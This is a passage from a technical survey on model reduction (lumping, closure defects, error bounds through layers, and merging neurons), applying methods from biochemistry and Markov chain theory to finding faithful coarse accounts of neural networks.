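Whether an exact reduction exists depends on the observable. If the observable is $x_2$ instead, the first row is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by $J_1$ gives (−2, 0, 4), and multiplying by $J_1$ again gives (4, 4, 0). These three directions span the whole space, so no reduction preserves $x_2$ without error.

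CLUE can produce large reductions. Ovchinnikov and colleagues applied it to models of a protein with several identical binding sites, each of which can be in four states. A model with eight sites needs 65,538 variables to track every configuration. With the amount of one free enzyme as the observable, CLUE reduced the model to six variables in 98 seconds. ERODE, a program whose macro-variables are plain sums over the blocks of a partition, reduced it to 167 variables. CLUE also reduced every smaller version of the model with at least two sites to six variables.

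One of the six macro-variables had no clear physical meaning. The algorithm determines which subspace to keep, but any set of axes for that subspace gives an equally small and correct reduction. Pogudin and Zhang searched for axes with no negative weights and as few nonzero weights as possible. In versions of the protein model with two to five sites, this produced a simple description in which four macro-variables each count the binding sites in one of the four states. In neural networks, closure could likewise identify a subspace that matters for the observable without identifying the individual features inside it. Choosing the axes would require another criterion.

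### ReLU layers

Transformers and many other networks use residual layers, which add their result to the activation state instead of replacing it. A residual ReLU layer with $n$ neurons computes

$$f(x)=x+\sum_{i=1}^{n}b_i\,\text{ReLU}(a_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

Neuron $i$ has a reading direction $a_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a writing direction $b_i$, along which it changes the activation state. Let $s_i(x)$ be 1 if the neuron is active at $x$ and 0 if it is not. The Jacobian is then

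$$J(x)=I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)\,b_ia_i^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose an account keeps the direction $r$ after this layer. By the Jacobian condition, the space of directions it keeps before the layer must contain

$$rJ(x)=r+\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)\,(r\cdot b_i)\,a_i^{\top}\quad\text{for every }x.$$

If two activation states lie on opposite sides of the boundary where neuron $i$ switches on, and every other neuron is unchanged, their values of $rJ(x)$ differ by $(r\cdot b_i)a_i^{\top}$. So if neuron $i$ writes to the kept direction, meaning that $r\cdot b_i$ is not zero, the account must also keep the neuron's reading direction $a_i$. Subtracting all these terms from $rJ(x)$ leaves $r$, which the account must keep as well.

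Keeping these directions is also sufficient, because the macro-variables then determine the old value of $r\cdot x$ and the activity of every neuron that can change it, and together these determine the new value.

This works well for the four-input network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its layers are not residual, so the account doesn't have to keep $r$ itself. The output neuron reads the sum of the four first-layer neurons, so that sum is the only macro-variable needed between the two layers. The four neurons read $a-b$, $b-a$, $c-d$ and $d-c$. These form two opposite pairs, so the account needs two macro-variables at the input, $a-b$ and $c-d$, instead of four. The account has the same two steps as the network. It is slightly finer than necessary, because a linear map cannot merge $a-b=2$ with $a-b=-2$. It has nine macrostates on the sixteen inputs,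 while the nonlinear map that records only whether each pair differs has four.

In a dense layer with unrelated weights, the product $r\cdot b_i$ is almost never exactly zero, so every neuron writes to the observable's direction and the account must keep every reading direction. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the activation state. If the layer has at least $d$ neurons, their reading directions will normally span the whole space, so nothing can be merged even one layer back from the observable. Transformer layers usually have several times $d$ neurons. If each layer has only $n < d$ neurons, reaching this point takes more layers, because the number of kept dimensions can rise from 1 to $n+1$, then to $2n+1$, and so on until it reaches $d$.

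Choosing the observable more carefully may not help either. In $d$ dimensions, a direction can be perpendicular to at most $d-1$ writing directions in general position. With $2d-1$ neurons or more, at least $d$ of them write to any chosen direction, and their reading directions again span the space. *Exact hierarchical reductions of dynamical models via linear transformations* (Demin, Demitraki and Pogudin, 2023) gives a general test for systems that repeat one step. If every possible matrix can be built by multiplying and adding the component matrices and the identity, the system has no linear reduction for any observable.

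The closest published parallel to the ReLU argument comes from chemistry. Eilertsen and colleagues consider networks of reactions whose rates can vary freely within some range, and prove that a linear reduction that works for all these rates must work for each reaction separately. A single reaction resembles a neuron, since its rate depends on certain molecules and it changes the state along one fixed direction. For each reaction, the reduction must therefore either keep every molecule that affects its rate or ignore the direction in which it changes the state. They call the resulting reductions "obvious". The chemical argument needs the rates to vary, but the ReLU argument applies even to one trained network with fixed weights, because different inputs switch different neurons on and off.

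The ReLU result depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for real networks:

- **Separate boundaries.** No two neurons may switch on at the same boundary. Two neurons with the same reading direction and constant could have opposite effects on $r$ that cancel, and the account could then ignore both. Smooth activation functions lead to the same conclusion as ReLU if no neuron's slope is a weighted sum of the other neurons' slopes and a constant.
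- **A full region of activation states.** The argument needs states on both sides of each boundary and small changes in every direction. Reachable states may occupy a much thinner set, in which case an account could ignore directions that no permitted input uses.
- **No attention or normalisation.** Attention brings in other token positions. Normalisation rescales the activation state by its overall size, which depends on the ignored directions as well as the kept ones. It would make zero-error reduction even harder.
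- **Linear maps.** A nonlinear map may succeed where every linear map fails, as the trivial solution always does.

Restricting the test to reachable states can make it trivial to pass. A language model has a finite number of possible inputs up to any given length, and so a finite number of reachable states. Almost any single direction assigns a different number to each of them. Every macrostate then contains just one activation state, so there is nothing to compare and closure holds. The function $g_l$ would be an enormous lookup table. A test on reachable states therefore also has to limit the complexity of $g_l$, for example by requiring that nearby macrostates lead to nearby macrostates.

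The weights of a ReLU layer directly provide its component matrices, which are $I$ and the products $b_ia_i^{\top}$. This avoids the usual alternative of sampling Jacobians at random points, which could miss rare behaviour. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (Jiménez-Pastor, Jacob and Pogudin, 2022) extended CLUE to equations that contain ratios of polynomials, and used sampling to avoid very long formulas. The method stops when a new Jacobian is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For these equations, every other Jacobian is then also a weighted sum of those sampled, with probability 1. ReLU layers have no such guarantee because their Jacobians stay constant over whole regions. If a neuron becomes active only on a rare trigger, it may be inactive at every sampled point, and the search could end without finding its input direction $a_i$.

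### Allowing small errors

A small change in a network's weights can break a zero-error reduction. For example, a residual layer might have two neurons that act on four numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The first neuron adds $\text{ReLU}(x_2+x_3)$ to $x_1$, and the second adds $\text{ReLU}(x_4)$ to $x_2$ and subtracts the same amount from $x_3$. If $x_1$ is the observable, a zero-error account needs only $x_1$ and $x_2+x_3$, however many copies of the layer the network has, because the second neuron never changes the sum. But if the second neuron subtracts only $0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x_4)$ from $x_3$, each layer increases the sum by $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_4)$, and a zero-error account of two or more layers must also keep $x_4$.

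*Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks* (Leguizamon-Robayo, Jiménez-Pastor and colleagues, 2024) relaxes CLUE by adding a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The algorithm keeps the rows of $L$ orthonormal. Whenever it multiplies a row by a component matrix, it measures the part of the product orthogonal to the existing rows, and adds a new row only if the length of that part exceeds $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives an exact reduction, and a large enough value leaves only the observable.

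In the four-number example, the row for $x_2+x_3$ has length 1 after division by $\sqrt2$, and the second neuron contributes $0.1/\sqrt2\approx0.07$ in the direction of $x_4$. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore drop $x_4$. The tolerance limits how fast the error grows with $x_4$, but not how large the error can get. After one layer, the sum is off by 0.1 if $x_4$ is 1 and by 5 if $x_4$ is 50.

To run the reduced model, Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues fill in the missing directions with zeros, which gives the rule $g(y)=Lf(L^{\top}y)$. The closure defect at $x$ is the distance between $Lf(x)$ and $Lf(L^{\top}Lx)$. They prove that the defect is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ over a bounded set of states, and that the error in the observable over a fixed period is at most proportional to the largest defect. The error bound grows exponentially with the length of the period, and they found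 it too loose for choosing $\varepsilon$ in practice, so they choose a maximum size for the reduced model and search for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that keeps the model within it.

They tested the method on eight published biochemical models. The table gives some results for four of them. The last column shows the error in the observable at the end of the simulation, relative to its correct value.

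| Model | Original variables | Zero-error reduction | Approximate reduction | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of a growth factor | 13 | none | 6 | 0.7% |
| Activation of a growth factor | 13 | none | 3 | 12% |
| Circadian clock of a fungus | 39 | 21 | 5 | 0.02% |
| Circadian clock of a fungus | 39 | 21 | 4 | 33% |
| Cell-surface receptor | 24 | 19 | 14 | 0.008% |
| Cell death | 17 | none | 14 | 1% |
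| Cell death | 17 | none | 12 | 93% |
| Cell death | 17 | none | 2 | 18% |

Allowing a small tolerance sometimes makes a much smaller model possible. The model of the fungus's clock shrinks from 21 variables to five with almost no final error, although removing one more variable makes it very inaccurate. In the cell death model, the version with two variables ends closer to the correct value than the version with twelve, so the size of a reduction is not a reliable guide to its accuracy.

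A small final error can hide larger errors earlier in a simulation. In the receptor model reduced to 14 variables, the observable ends within 0.008% of the correct value of about 100, but at some point during the simulation it is wrong by 49. The original model settles into a steady state, and the reduced model reaches the same state by a different path. A simplified model of a neural network could likewise give the right output despite errors in the middle layers, so a test of faithfulness should measure the closure defect at each layer.

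Leguizamon-Robayo and colleagues also returned to the model of a protein with identical binding sites. They changed the rate of each reaction by a random amount of up to 5%, so the model could no longer be reduced to six variables without error. Their algorithm still found reductions to four or five variables for proteins with two to five sites, with final errors of 0.3% to 2.6%. This is encouraging for trained networks, where one might hope to find nearly regular structures. However, the search was slow, taking more than six hours for the largest version, which had 1,032 variables.

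A ReLU layer would allow a simpler calculation. Given a kept direction $r$ of length 1, one could ignore neuron $i$ if $|r\cdot b_i|$ multiplied by the length of the part of $a_i$ outside the kept space is at most $\varepsilon$. No published work appears to have tried this on a trained language model. Many small contributions can add up, however. If an account ignores 3,000 neurons that each contribute a slope of 0.01, their combined slope could be as large as 30 if they all point the same way, or around 0.5 if their directions are random. A useful test would therefore also have to measure the combined effect of the ignored neurons on actual activation states.

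### How often real systems reduce

Biochemical models often have zero-error reductions. In *A large-scale assessment of exact lumping of quantitative models*, Perez-Verona, Tribastone and Vandin (2021) tested 574 models from the public database BioModels and could reduce 371 of them, or just over 64%. They considered only reductions that sort the variables into blocks. Their figure includes both forward reductions, which correspond to ordinary lumpability, and backward reductions, which correspond to exact lumpability and require the variables in a block to start with equal values.

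This figure overstates how often constrained lumping would succeed. The database does not record which variables the modellers cared about, so Perez-Verona and colleagues computed the forward reductions without protecting any observable. Some of these reductions may merge the quantity a model was built to predict with other variables. On the other hand, they did not consider general linear maps, which can give reductions that blocks cannot. Demin and colleagues considered such maps, also without fixing an observable, and found at least one reduction in 202 of 208 BioModels models. In 48 of those 202, the only reductions had macro-variables that never change.

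Several features of biochemical models make reduction easier, and trained networks may lack them. Most reactions involve only a few molecules, so the equations are sparse. Many models contain end products that affect nothing else, so a reduced model can omit them without losing accuracy. In a model of bacterial signalling, CLUE removed six of the 21 variables because they did not influence the observable. Modellers also build in symmetry, for example by giving identical binding sites the same reaction rates. In a dense neural network, most neurons take input from and contribute to many directions, and nothing in ordinary training makes two weights exactly equal.

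Trained weights are not random, though. Eilertsen and colleagues study what they call critical parameters, values at which a system gains reductions that it lacks at most other values. In a simple case, one molecule turns into a second at rate $k$, and the second decays at rate $\ell$. For a given number $a$, the value of the weighted sum $ax_1+x_2$ of their amounts determines the sum's rate of change only if $a=k/(k-\ell)$. If the rates nearly satisfy this equation, the sum's value approximately determines its rate of change. Training could bring a network's weights close to critical values if a regular structure helps with the task, as it might when several inputs play the same role. Researchers would have to measure whether this happens in language models, and for which observables.

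## Theory: how far an approximate account can drift

A trained network is unlikely to satisfy closure perfectly, so a coarse account of it will usually make a small error at each step. How useful the account is after many steps depends on how those errors combine. In a Markov chain they add up at worst and often fade, but the layers of a network can multiply them.

### Measuring the closure defect

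For a Markov chain, the closure defect at a state $x$ compares two distributions over the next block: the true one, and the one the account gives for the block that contains $x$. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences. For a state $x$ in block $A$, the defect is

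$$\delta(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{B}\Big|\sum_{y\in B}P(x,y)-Q(A,B)\Big|.$$

The altered three-state chain moves from block $A$ to block $B$ with probability 0.3 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2. An account with rows (0.65, 0.35) and (0.4, 0.6) uses their average, 0.35, for that move. Its defect is 0.05 at states 1 and 2, and 0 at state 3.

The worst-case defect is the largest value over all states, which is 0.05 here. The average defect weights each state by how often it occurs. In the long run this chain spends 26/49 of its time in $A$, so the average is about 0.027. The gap can be much larger. If an account is completely wrong on one activation state in 100,000 and perfect on the rest, its worst-case defect is 1 and its average is 0.00001. Researchers can estimate the average from recorded activations, but that average holds only for the inputs that produced those activations, while the worst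 case also covers unrecorded states.

*On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) uses a related worst-case measure. A chain is ε-lumpable if, for any two states in the same block, the probabilities of moving to any given block differ by at most ε. The altered chain has ε = 0.1. This measure considers each target block separately, so a chain with a small ε can still have a large defect. With 1,000 blocks, differences of 0.001 per block can give a total variation distance of 0.5.

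### How errors build up in a Markov chain

Let $p_k$ be the true distribution over states after $k$ steps, and let $q_k$ be the account's distribution over blocks. The true distribution over blocks is $p_kM$, where $M$ is the matrix of the coarse map. One step later, the account's error is

$$q_{k+1}-p_{k+1}M=(q_k-p_kM)\,Q+p_k\,(MQ-PM).$$

The first term is the existing error, carried forward by the account's own step. That step cannot make it larger, because a transition table never increases the total variation distance between two distributions. The second term is the new error, which is at most the average defect over the states the chain occupies at that moment, and so at most the worst-case defect $\delta$. The total error therefore grows by at most $\delta$ per step, and an account that starts with the right block probabilities is off by at most $k\delta$ after $k$ steps. For the altered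 chain, this simple bound reaches 0.5 after ten steps. After twenty it reaches 1, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

The simple bound ignores the fact that old errors shrink. The account's two rows are only 0.25 apart, so each step reduces any existing difference in block probabilities to a quarter of its size. If $c$ is the largest distance between two rows of $Q$, the error $e_k$ satisfies

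$$e_{k+1}\le c\,e_k+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k\le\delta\,\frac{1-c^k}{1-c}\quad\text{if }e_0=0\text{ and }c<1.$$

With $c=0.25$, the error stays below 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067, however long the chain runs. *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains* (Michel, 2025) proves a bound of the same form for continuous time, but uses the rate at which differences shrink in the full chain instead of in the account.

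The true error is even smaller. If the chain starts in state 2, the account is off by 0.05 after one step, 0.033 after two and 0.017 after three, and the error eventually settles at about 0.003. The account overstates the chance of staying in $A$ from state 2 and understates it from state 1. Since the chain visits the two states almost equally often, these errors nearly cancel. The bound is larger because it must also hold for chains whose errors are all in the same direction.

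Errors don't shrink if the macrostate records something irreversible, such as whether a language model has already produced a forbidden output. Suppose an account puts the chance of a forbidden output at zero for every token, when it is really 1%. After ten tokens the true probability is 9.6%, so the account's error is close to the simple bound of 10%. To guarantee an error of at most 5% over a 1,000-token answer, the simple bound requires a defect of at most 0.00005 per token.

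### Predicting states as well as blocks

In *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, Fabian Michel and Markus Siegle use the account for a harder task, approximating the probability of every original state. They spread each block's probability over its states in fixed proportions, given by the rows of a matrix $W$. Their defect is the difference between $QW$ (the account's step followed by spreading) and $WP$ (spreading followed by the chain's step). They measure error as the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, and prove that each step increases it by at most the largest row sum of $|QW-WP|$.

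They also prove that this bound is tight for the first step. For any chain and account, some starting distribution makes the first error equal to the bound. A better general bound therefore needs information beyond the size of the defect, such as how fast differences shrink.

Michel and Siegle show that their defect is zero for an exactly lumpable chain if the states in each block get equal shares, but that it can be nonzero for an ordinarily lumpable one. The table illustrates this with the three versions of the three-state chain, giving both defects as total variation distances with equal shares for states 1 and 2.

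| Second row of the chain | Lumpability | Defect for blocks | Defect for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | ordinary | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | neither | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | exact | 0.1 | 0 |

The zero in the last row means no error only if the probability starts out in equal shares within each block. If the chain is certain to start in state 2, equal shares are wrong by 0.5 from the outset, and the bound has to include this initial error. In the extreme case, all the states of any chain can be merged into a single block with zero defect by spreading the probability according to the long-run distribution, but all of the loss is then in the initial error. Computing the defect for blocks requires no assumption about the proportions inside a block.

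The defect for states limits how much the account's long-run distribution would change in one step of the real chain, but not how far it is from the real chain's long-run distribution. In a three-state counterexample from Michel and Siegle, the defect is 0.344 and the distance is 0.351. The distance can exceed the defect by far more if the chain moves slowly. Suppose a chain with two states moves from the first to the second with probability 0.001 and back with probability 0.003. The distribution (0.5, 0.5) changes by only 0.001 in a step, but it is 0.25 away from the long-run distribution, which is (0.75, 0.25).

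### Searching for accounts with small defects

Michel and Siegle compared algorithms that look for good blocks. One starts with all the states in a single block and splits blocks until states in the same block have nearly the same incoming probabilities. Another groups states using a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a matrix. It suits chains in which the exact state after a jump into a block doesn't depend on where the jump started. On 100 random chains built to nearly have this property, with 200 states in 20 hidden blocks, the second method's defect fell sharply at 20 blocks, while the splitting method needed about 120 blocks to do as well.

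The splitting method did better on models of real systems. The table gives some of its results, with defects measured as sums of absolute differences. The last column is 2, the largest possible error, divided by the defect.

| Model | States | Blocks | Defect per step | Steps until the simple bound is useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone network | 842 | 234 | 0 | never |
| Mobile phone network | 842 | 123 | 0.0019 | about 1,050 |
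| Workstation clusters | 15,540 | 5,523 | 0 | never |
| Workstation clusters | 15,540 | 2,537 | 0.0022 | about 910 |
| Bacterial gene expression | 43,957 | 30,476 | 0.0060 | about 330 |
| Predators and prey | 10,201 | 9,972 | 0.0057 | about 350 |

The phone network can be reduced to 234 blocks without error because its three phones are identical. The approximate blocks can also be easy to interpret. The largest of the 123 contains 78 states in which one phone is idle, the other two are waiting for or releasing network resources, and the channels still have room.

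The predator and prey model shows that an account can have a small defect and still be of little use. Merging all 10,201 states into one block gave a defect of only 0.0092, because the uniform distribution is nearly stationary for this chain, but such an account is useless unless the chain starts close to that distribution. The steps are also very short, at about 2,078 per unit of time, so 350 of them cover only 0.17 units. Similarly, if each residual layer changes the activation state only slightly, an account that predicts no change will have a small defect, so it helps to compare the defect with the size of the change.

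Measuring the defect of a finished account is also better than relying on the tolerance used in the search. Michel and Siegle prove an upper limit on the defect that depends on the tolerance and the number and sizes of the blocks. For the phone network in continuous time, this limit was 947, but the actual defect was 0.057.

An account can also be exact at first and become inaccurate later. Sonnentag, Michel and Siegle (2025), in *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains*, build a reduced system whose variables are weighted combinations of all the states. With $j$ variables, it reproduces the chain's distribution exactly for the first $j-1$ steps from a chosen start, which no smaller system can do. Errors may appear after that. The reduced system is no longer a Markov chain, and its variables can't naturally be read as groups of states. Agreement over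 a few layers or tokens is therefore weak evidence of later agreement, especially if researchers fitted the account to the same inputs.

### A measure based on information

*Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck* (2013) judges a way of merging states by a Kullback-Leibler divergence rate. This is the average number of bits per step that one loses by predicting the sequence of blocks with the best possible Markov chain instead of with its true probabilities. For a chain in its long-run distribution, the loss equals the help that earlier blocks give in predicting the next one:

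$$R=I(\text{earlier blocks};\ \text{next block}\mid\text{present block}).$$

For the altered three-state chain, $R$ is only about 0.00002 bits. If the chain starts in its long-run distribution, Pinsker's inequality, which converts divergence into total variation distance, guarantees that the probability of any event over $k$ steps is wrong by at most $\sqrt{kR\ln 2/2}$. For 100 steps this is less than 0.03. The bound covers whole sequences of blocks and grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

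However, the rate says nothing about a particular starting state or a new distribution of inputs. In the four-state chain whose blocks look like fair coin tosses, $R$ is zero even though the current state completely determines the next block. A stricter measure replaces the earlier blocks with the present detailed state:

$$I(\text{present state};\ \text{next block}\mid\text{present block}).$$

This is an upper bound on $R$, and it is zero only if every state that occurs in the long run satisfies ordinary lumpability. For the altered chain it is about 0.004 bits, roughly 250 times $R$. It would therefore be a better test of closure than $R$, but it is still an average, so a dangerous state that almost never occurs adds almost nothing to it.

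### How errors build up through layers

Total variation distance does not suit activation states, because it counts any two different states as completely different, even if they differ by a millionth. Michel replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Existing errors can then grow, since a step may carry nearby states apart. The relevant quantity is the coarse Ricci curvature,

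$$\kappa(x,y)=1-\frac{\text{distance between the next-step distributions from }x\text{ and }y}{\text{distance between }x\text{ and }y}.$$

Differences shrink if the curvature is positive everywhere. If it is negative somewhere, the error bound can grow exponentially, as Michel found for several published models. A network layer is the special case in which each state has only one successor. If a layer doubles the distance between two states, its curvature for that pair is −1.

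For layers, it is more common to work with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. Let $x_l$ be the activation state that enters layer $l$, and let $\delta_l$ be the worst-case closure defect of that layer, meaning the largest distance between $p_{l+1}(f_l(x))$ and $g_l(p_l(x))$. Suppose the account starts from the correct macrostate and then runs by itself. If its error on entering layer $l$ is $e_l$, its own step can multiply that error by at most $K_l$, the Lipschitz constant of $g_l$, and the layer's defect adds at most $\delta_l$:

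$$e_{l+1}\le K_le_l+\delta_l.$$

Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

$$e_{N+1}\le\sum_{l=1}^{N}\delta_l\,K_{l+1}K_{l+2}\cdots K_N.$$

The bound multiplies each layer's defect by the constants of all later layers, so early errors can matter most. With a defect of 0.01 and a constant of 2 in every layer, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and about 43 million after 32. The bound is very sensitive to the constant. After 32 layers, it is 2.0 with a constant of 1.1 and 0.32 with a constant of 1. With a constant of 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1, however many layers there are.

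These constants are properties of the account, which may be small enough to analyse. But an account can be as sensitive as the network's own layer if it runs that layer on a filled-in activation state, as approximate constrained lumping does. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the standard upper bound on a whole network's sensitivity, which is also the product of its layers' constants. Self-attention makes sensitivity harder to bound because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. Finite bounds exist only for inputs of limited size, and they increase with the length of the text.

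Exponential growth can be real, rather than an artefact of a crude proof. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) constructs normalised networks whose outputs become exponentially more sensitive to their weights as depth increases, even though no weight matrix has a norm above 1. Small weights alone therefore do not rule out exponential growth, but these are deliberately bad cases and do not show that trained language models behave this way.

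### Tightening the bound for layers

Multiplying the constants of separate layers can greatly overestimate the error. In the earlier example with four numbers, each layer adds $\text{ReLU}(s)$ to $x_1$, where $s=x_2+x_3$, and adds $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x_4)$ to $s$. An account that keeps only $x_1$ and $s$ treats $s$ as constant. If $x_4=1$ and $s$ starts at 1, the account's defect is 0.1 per layer, and its error in $x_1$ is 0.3 after three layers and 49.6 after 32.

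The account's step has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.62, so the product bound is 0.52 after three layers but about 790,000 after 32. The product bound assumes that every layer amplifies the whole error by 1.62. But an error in $s$ feeds into $x_1$ without increasing the error in $s$, so $k$ layers multiply an error by roughly $k$ rather than $1.62^k$. Using one constant for all the later layers combined lowers the bound to about 50, almost exactly the true error. Such combined constants are harder to calculate for larger accounts with many ReLU boundaries. Even with a tight bound, this account is still inaccurate, since it predicts that $x_1$ will rise by 32 when it actually rises by 81.6.

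Local constants can also help, because if the account's error is at most $e_l$ on entering a layer, only its behaviour within that distance of its current macrostate matters. A neuron that stays off throughout this region cannot amplify the error. The method works best while the error is small, because a larger region may include the point where a neuron switches on, which can make the constant jump.

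Cardelli, Squillace and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to differential equations in *Formal lumping of polynomial differential equations through approximate equivalences*. They adjust a nearly lumpable system until it is perfectly lumpable, for example by changing rates of 1.99 and 2.01 to 2.00. They then linearize the adjusted system along its path and calculate an amplifier $\lambda$. If the adjustment is small enough, the error at every moment is at most $\lambda$ times the adjustment. The permitted adjustments are small, but the researchers found them large enough to cover manufacturing tolerances in electric circuits. Nobody appears to have tried an equivalent calculation on a language model.

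Restricting the bound to reachable states would lower the defects and the constants, and would keep the inputs to attention within a limited range. But a sample of recorded states does not cover the whole reachable set, so a guarantee needs a region known to contain every reachable state. Also, once the account has made an error, its macrostate may not correspond to any reachable state, so the constants must also cover the gap between that macrostate and the reachable ones.

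Developers could instead design networks for which the bound stays small. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) shows that multiplying each residual layer's contribution by $1/N$ in a network of $N$ layers can keep the total amplification below a fixed number at any depth. If each layer of a 32-layer account has a constant of $1+1/32$, defects of 0.01 in each layer add up to at most 0.54. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) limits the sensitivity of each layer during training, which gives a known bound for the finished transformer. Neither approach reduces the closure defect itself.

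If only one observable matters, it is possible to avoid Lipschitz constants altogether on any input that someone has run. Let $v_l$ be the account's prediction of the observable when it starts from the true macrostate at layer $l$ and runs to the end. Then $v_1$ is the account's ordinary prediction, and $v_{N+1}$ is the true value. The total error is exactly

$$v_{N+1}-v_1=\sum_{l=1}^{N}(v_{l+1}-v_l).$$

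Each term is the effect of one layer's defect on the observable, and opposite effects cancel. In the four-number example with 32 layers, the first layer's defect contributes 3.1 to the error in $x_1$, the second contributes 3.0, and the last contributes nothing. Researchers could use this calculation to decide which layers to model more carefully. To support a claim about all permitted inputs, they would still have to bound each term on untested inputs.

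## Weights: merging neurons without changing what the network computes

Conditions on a network's weights cover every input, including untested ones. The best-developed conditions concern merging neurons rather than activation states. They come mostly from compression research, which aims to make networks smaller so that they take less compute to run or are easier to verify.

### Merging without error

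Prabhakar sorts the neurons of each hidden layer into groups and leaves every input and output in a group of its own. Neurons can share a group if their activation functions, biases and total incoming weights from each group match. If $W(u,v)$ is the weight from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$, the condition on the totals is

$$\sum_{u\in G}W(u,v)=\sum_{u\in G}W(u,v')\quad\text{for every group }G\text{ in the layer below.}$$

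Prabhakar's example is a network with two hidden layers of three ReLU neurons each and zero biases. The first two neurons of the lower hidden layer form a group. They feed one neuron in the upper hidden layer with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2. Both pairs of weights sum to 4, so those two upper neurons can also form a group. The reduced network replaces each group with one neuron, and the weight between the two new neurons is 4.

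The individual weights don't have to match, because the two lower neurons always have the same value. If that value is 5, the upper neurons receive 1 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 and 2 × 5 + 2 × 5 = 20. If the lower neurons had the values 5 and 6, the upper ones would receive 23 and 22, and merging them would cause an error.

The proof that merging leaves the outputs unchanged goes layer by layer from the inputs. Two neurons in the first hidden layer share a group only if they have the same weight from each input, so they always have equal values. In the next layer, each neuron's input is a sum over the groups below, where each group contributes its common value times the total weight from that group. Neurons in the same group have the same total weight from each group below, so their values are equal too, and the argument repeats up to the output. A merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the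 old ones, so the layer above receives exactly the same input as before.

Reduction therefore has to start from exact copies. If no two neurons in the first hidden layer are identical, each forms its own group, and neurons in the second layer can merge only if all their individual weights match. A network in which no layer contains two identical neurons cannot shrink. Equal sums such as 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 let neurons with different weights merge only if the layer below already has copies.

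To find the groups, Prabhakar's algorithm starts with the largest ones that the activation functions and biases allow. It then splits any group whose members receive different totals from some group below, until no such group remains. Prabhakar proves that this gives the smallest network obtainable under the condition. Checking a proposed grouping takes time proportional to the number of connections.

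However, the condition has little to do with whether a network has a simple explanation. In the four-input network that checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, no first-layer neurons can merge because their incoming weights all differ, yet the network has a faithful account with only four macrostates. Conversely, if one copied every hidden neuron of a network and halved the outgoing weights, merging under the condition would remove half the hidden neurons but only restore the original network.

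### Allowing small differences

Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which biases and incoming totals may differ by up to $\delta$ within a group. In one example, two neurons receive the same input with weights 0.8 and 1.0. With $\delta=0.2$ they can merge, and the merged neuron can have either weight, so the reduced network is no longer unique. There may also be no single best grouping. The example has a third neuron whose weight is within 0.2 of the second neuron's but not of the first's, so the second can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot merge.

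Prabhakar bounds the resulting error in the outputs. For a network with $k$ layers of ReLU neurons, let $n$ be the largest number of neurons in a layer, $w$ the largest weight (ignoring signs), $g$ the largest number of groups in a layer and $M$ a limit on the neurons' values. If the two networks start from the same input, the error is at most

$$b\,\frac{(2a)^k-1}{2a-1},\qquad\text{where }a=nw\text{ and }b=(gM+1)\,\delta.$$

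Here $b$ limits the new error from each layer. Each of the $g$ totals can be wrong by $\delta$ and multiplies a value of up to $M$, and the bias can also be wrong by $\delta$. The factor $a$ limits how much a layer can amplify errors from below. (The published theorem has $(2/a)^k$ instead of $(2a)^k$, but this is a misprint, as the recursion in its proof shows.)

This bound is very loose. For three layers of 100 neurons with weights up to 0.1, values up to 1 and 50 groups per layer, $a=10$ and $b=51\delta$, so the bound is about 21,500$\delta$. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would require the totals to agree to within about 0.000005. The bound is based on the worst case, in which every weight is as large as the largest one and no errors cancel, which is unlikely in practice. Prabhakar left experiments to later work.

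### Proportional weights

Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Neural Networks Reduction via Lumping* that Prabhakar's condition is exact lumpability with weights in place of probabilities. The condition keeps the neurons in a group equal in value, just as exact lumpability keeps the states in a block of a Markov chain equally likely.

They then extended the condition to neurons that are multiples of each other. This works for ReLU because $\text{ReLU}(ry)=r\,\text{ReLU}(y)$ for any positive number $r$. If neuron $t$'s incoming weights and bias are $r$ times those of neuron $v$, then $t$'s value is always $r$ times $v$'s. One can therefore delete $t$ and add $r$ times its outgoing weights to those of $v$. For example, if $r=2$ and a neuron above has a weight of 3 from $v$ and 0.5 from $t$, its new weight from $v$ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The method also works for leaky ReLU,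 which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, but not for activation functions such as the sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1.

Ressi and colleagues call this condition proportional exact lumpability. Each neuron $v$ has a positive scale factor $\rho(v)$, chosen so that $\rho(v)$ times the neuron's value is the same throughout its group. Two neurons $v$ and $v'$ can share a group if $\rho(v)$ times the bias of $v$ equals $\rho(v')$ times the bias of $v'$, and if

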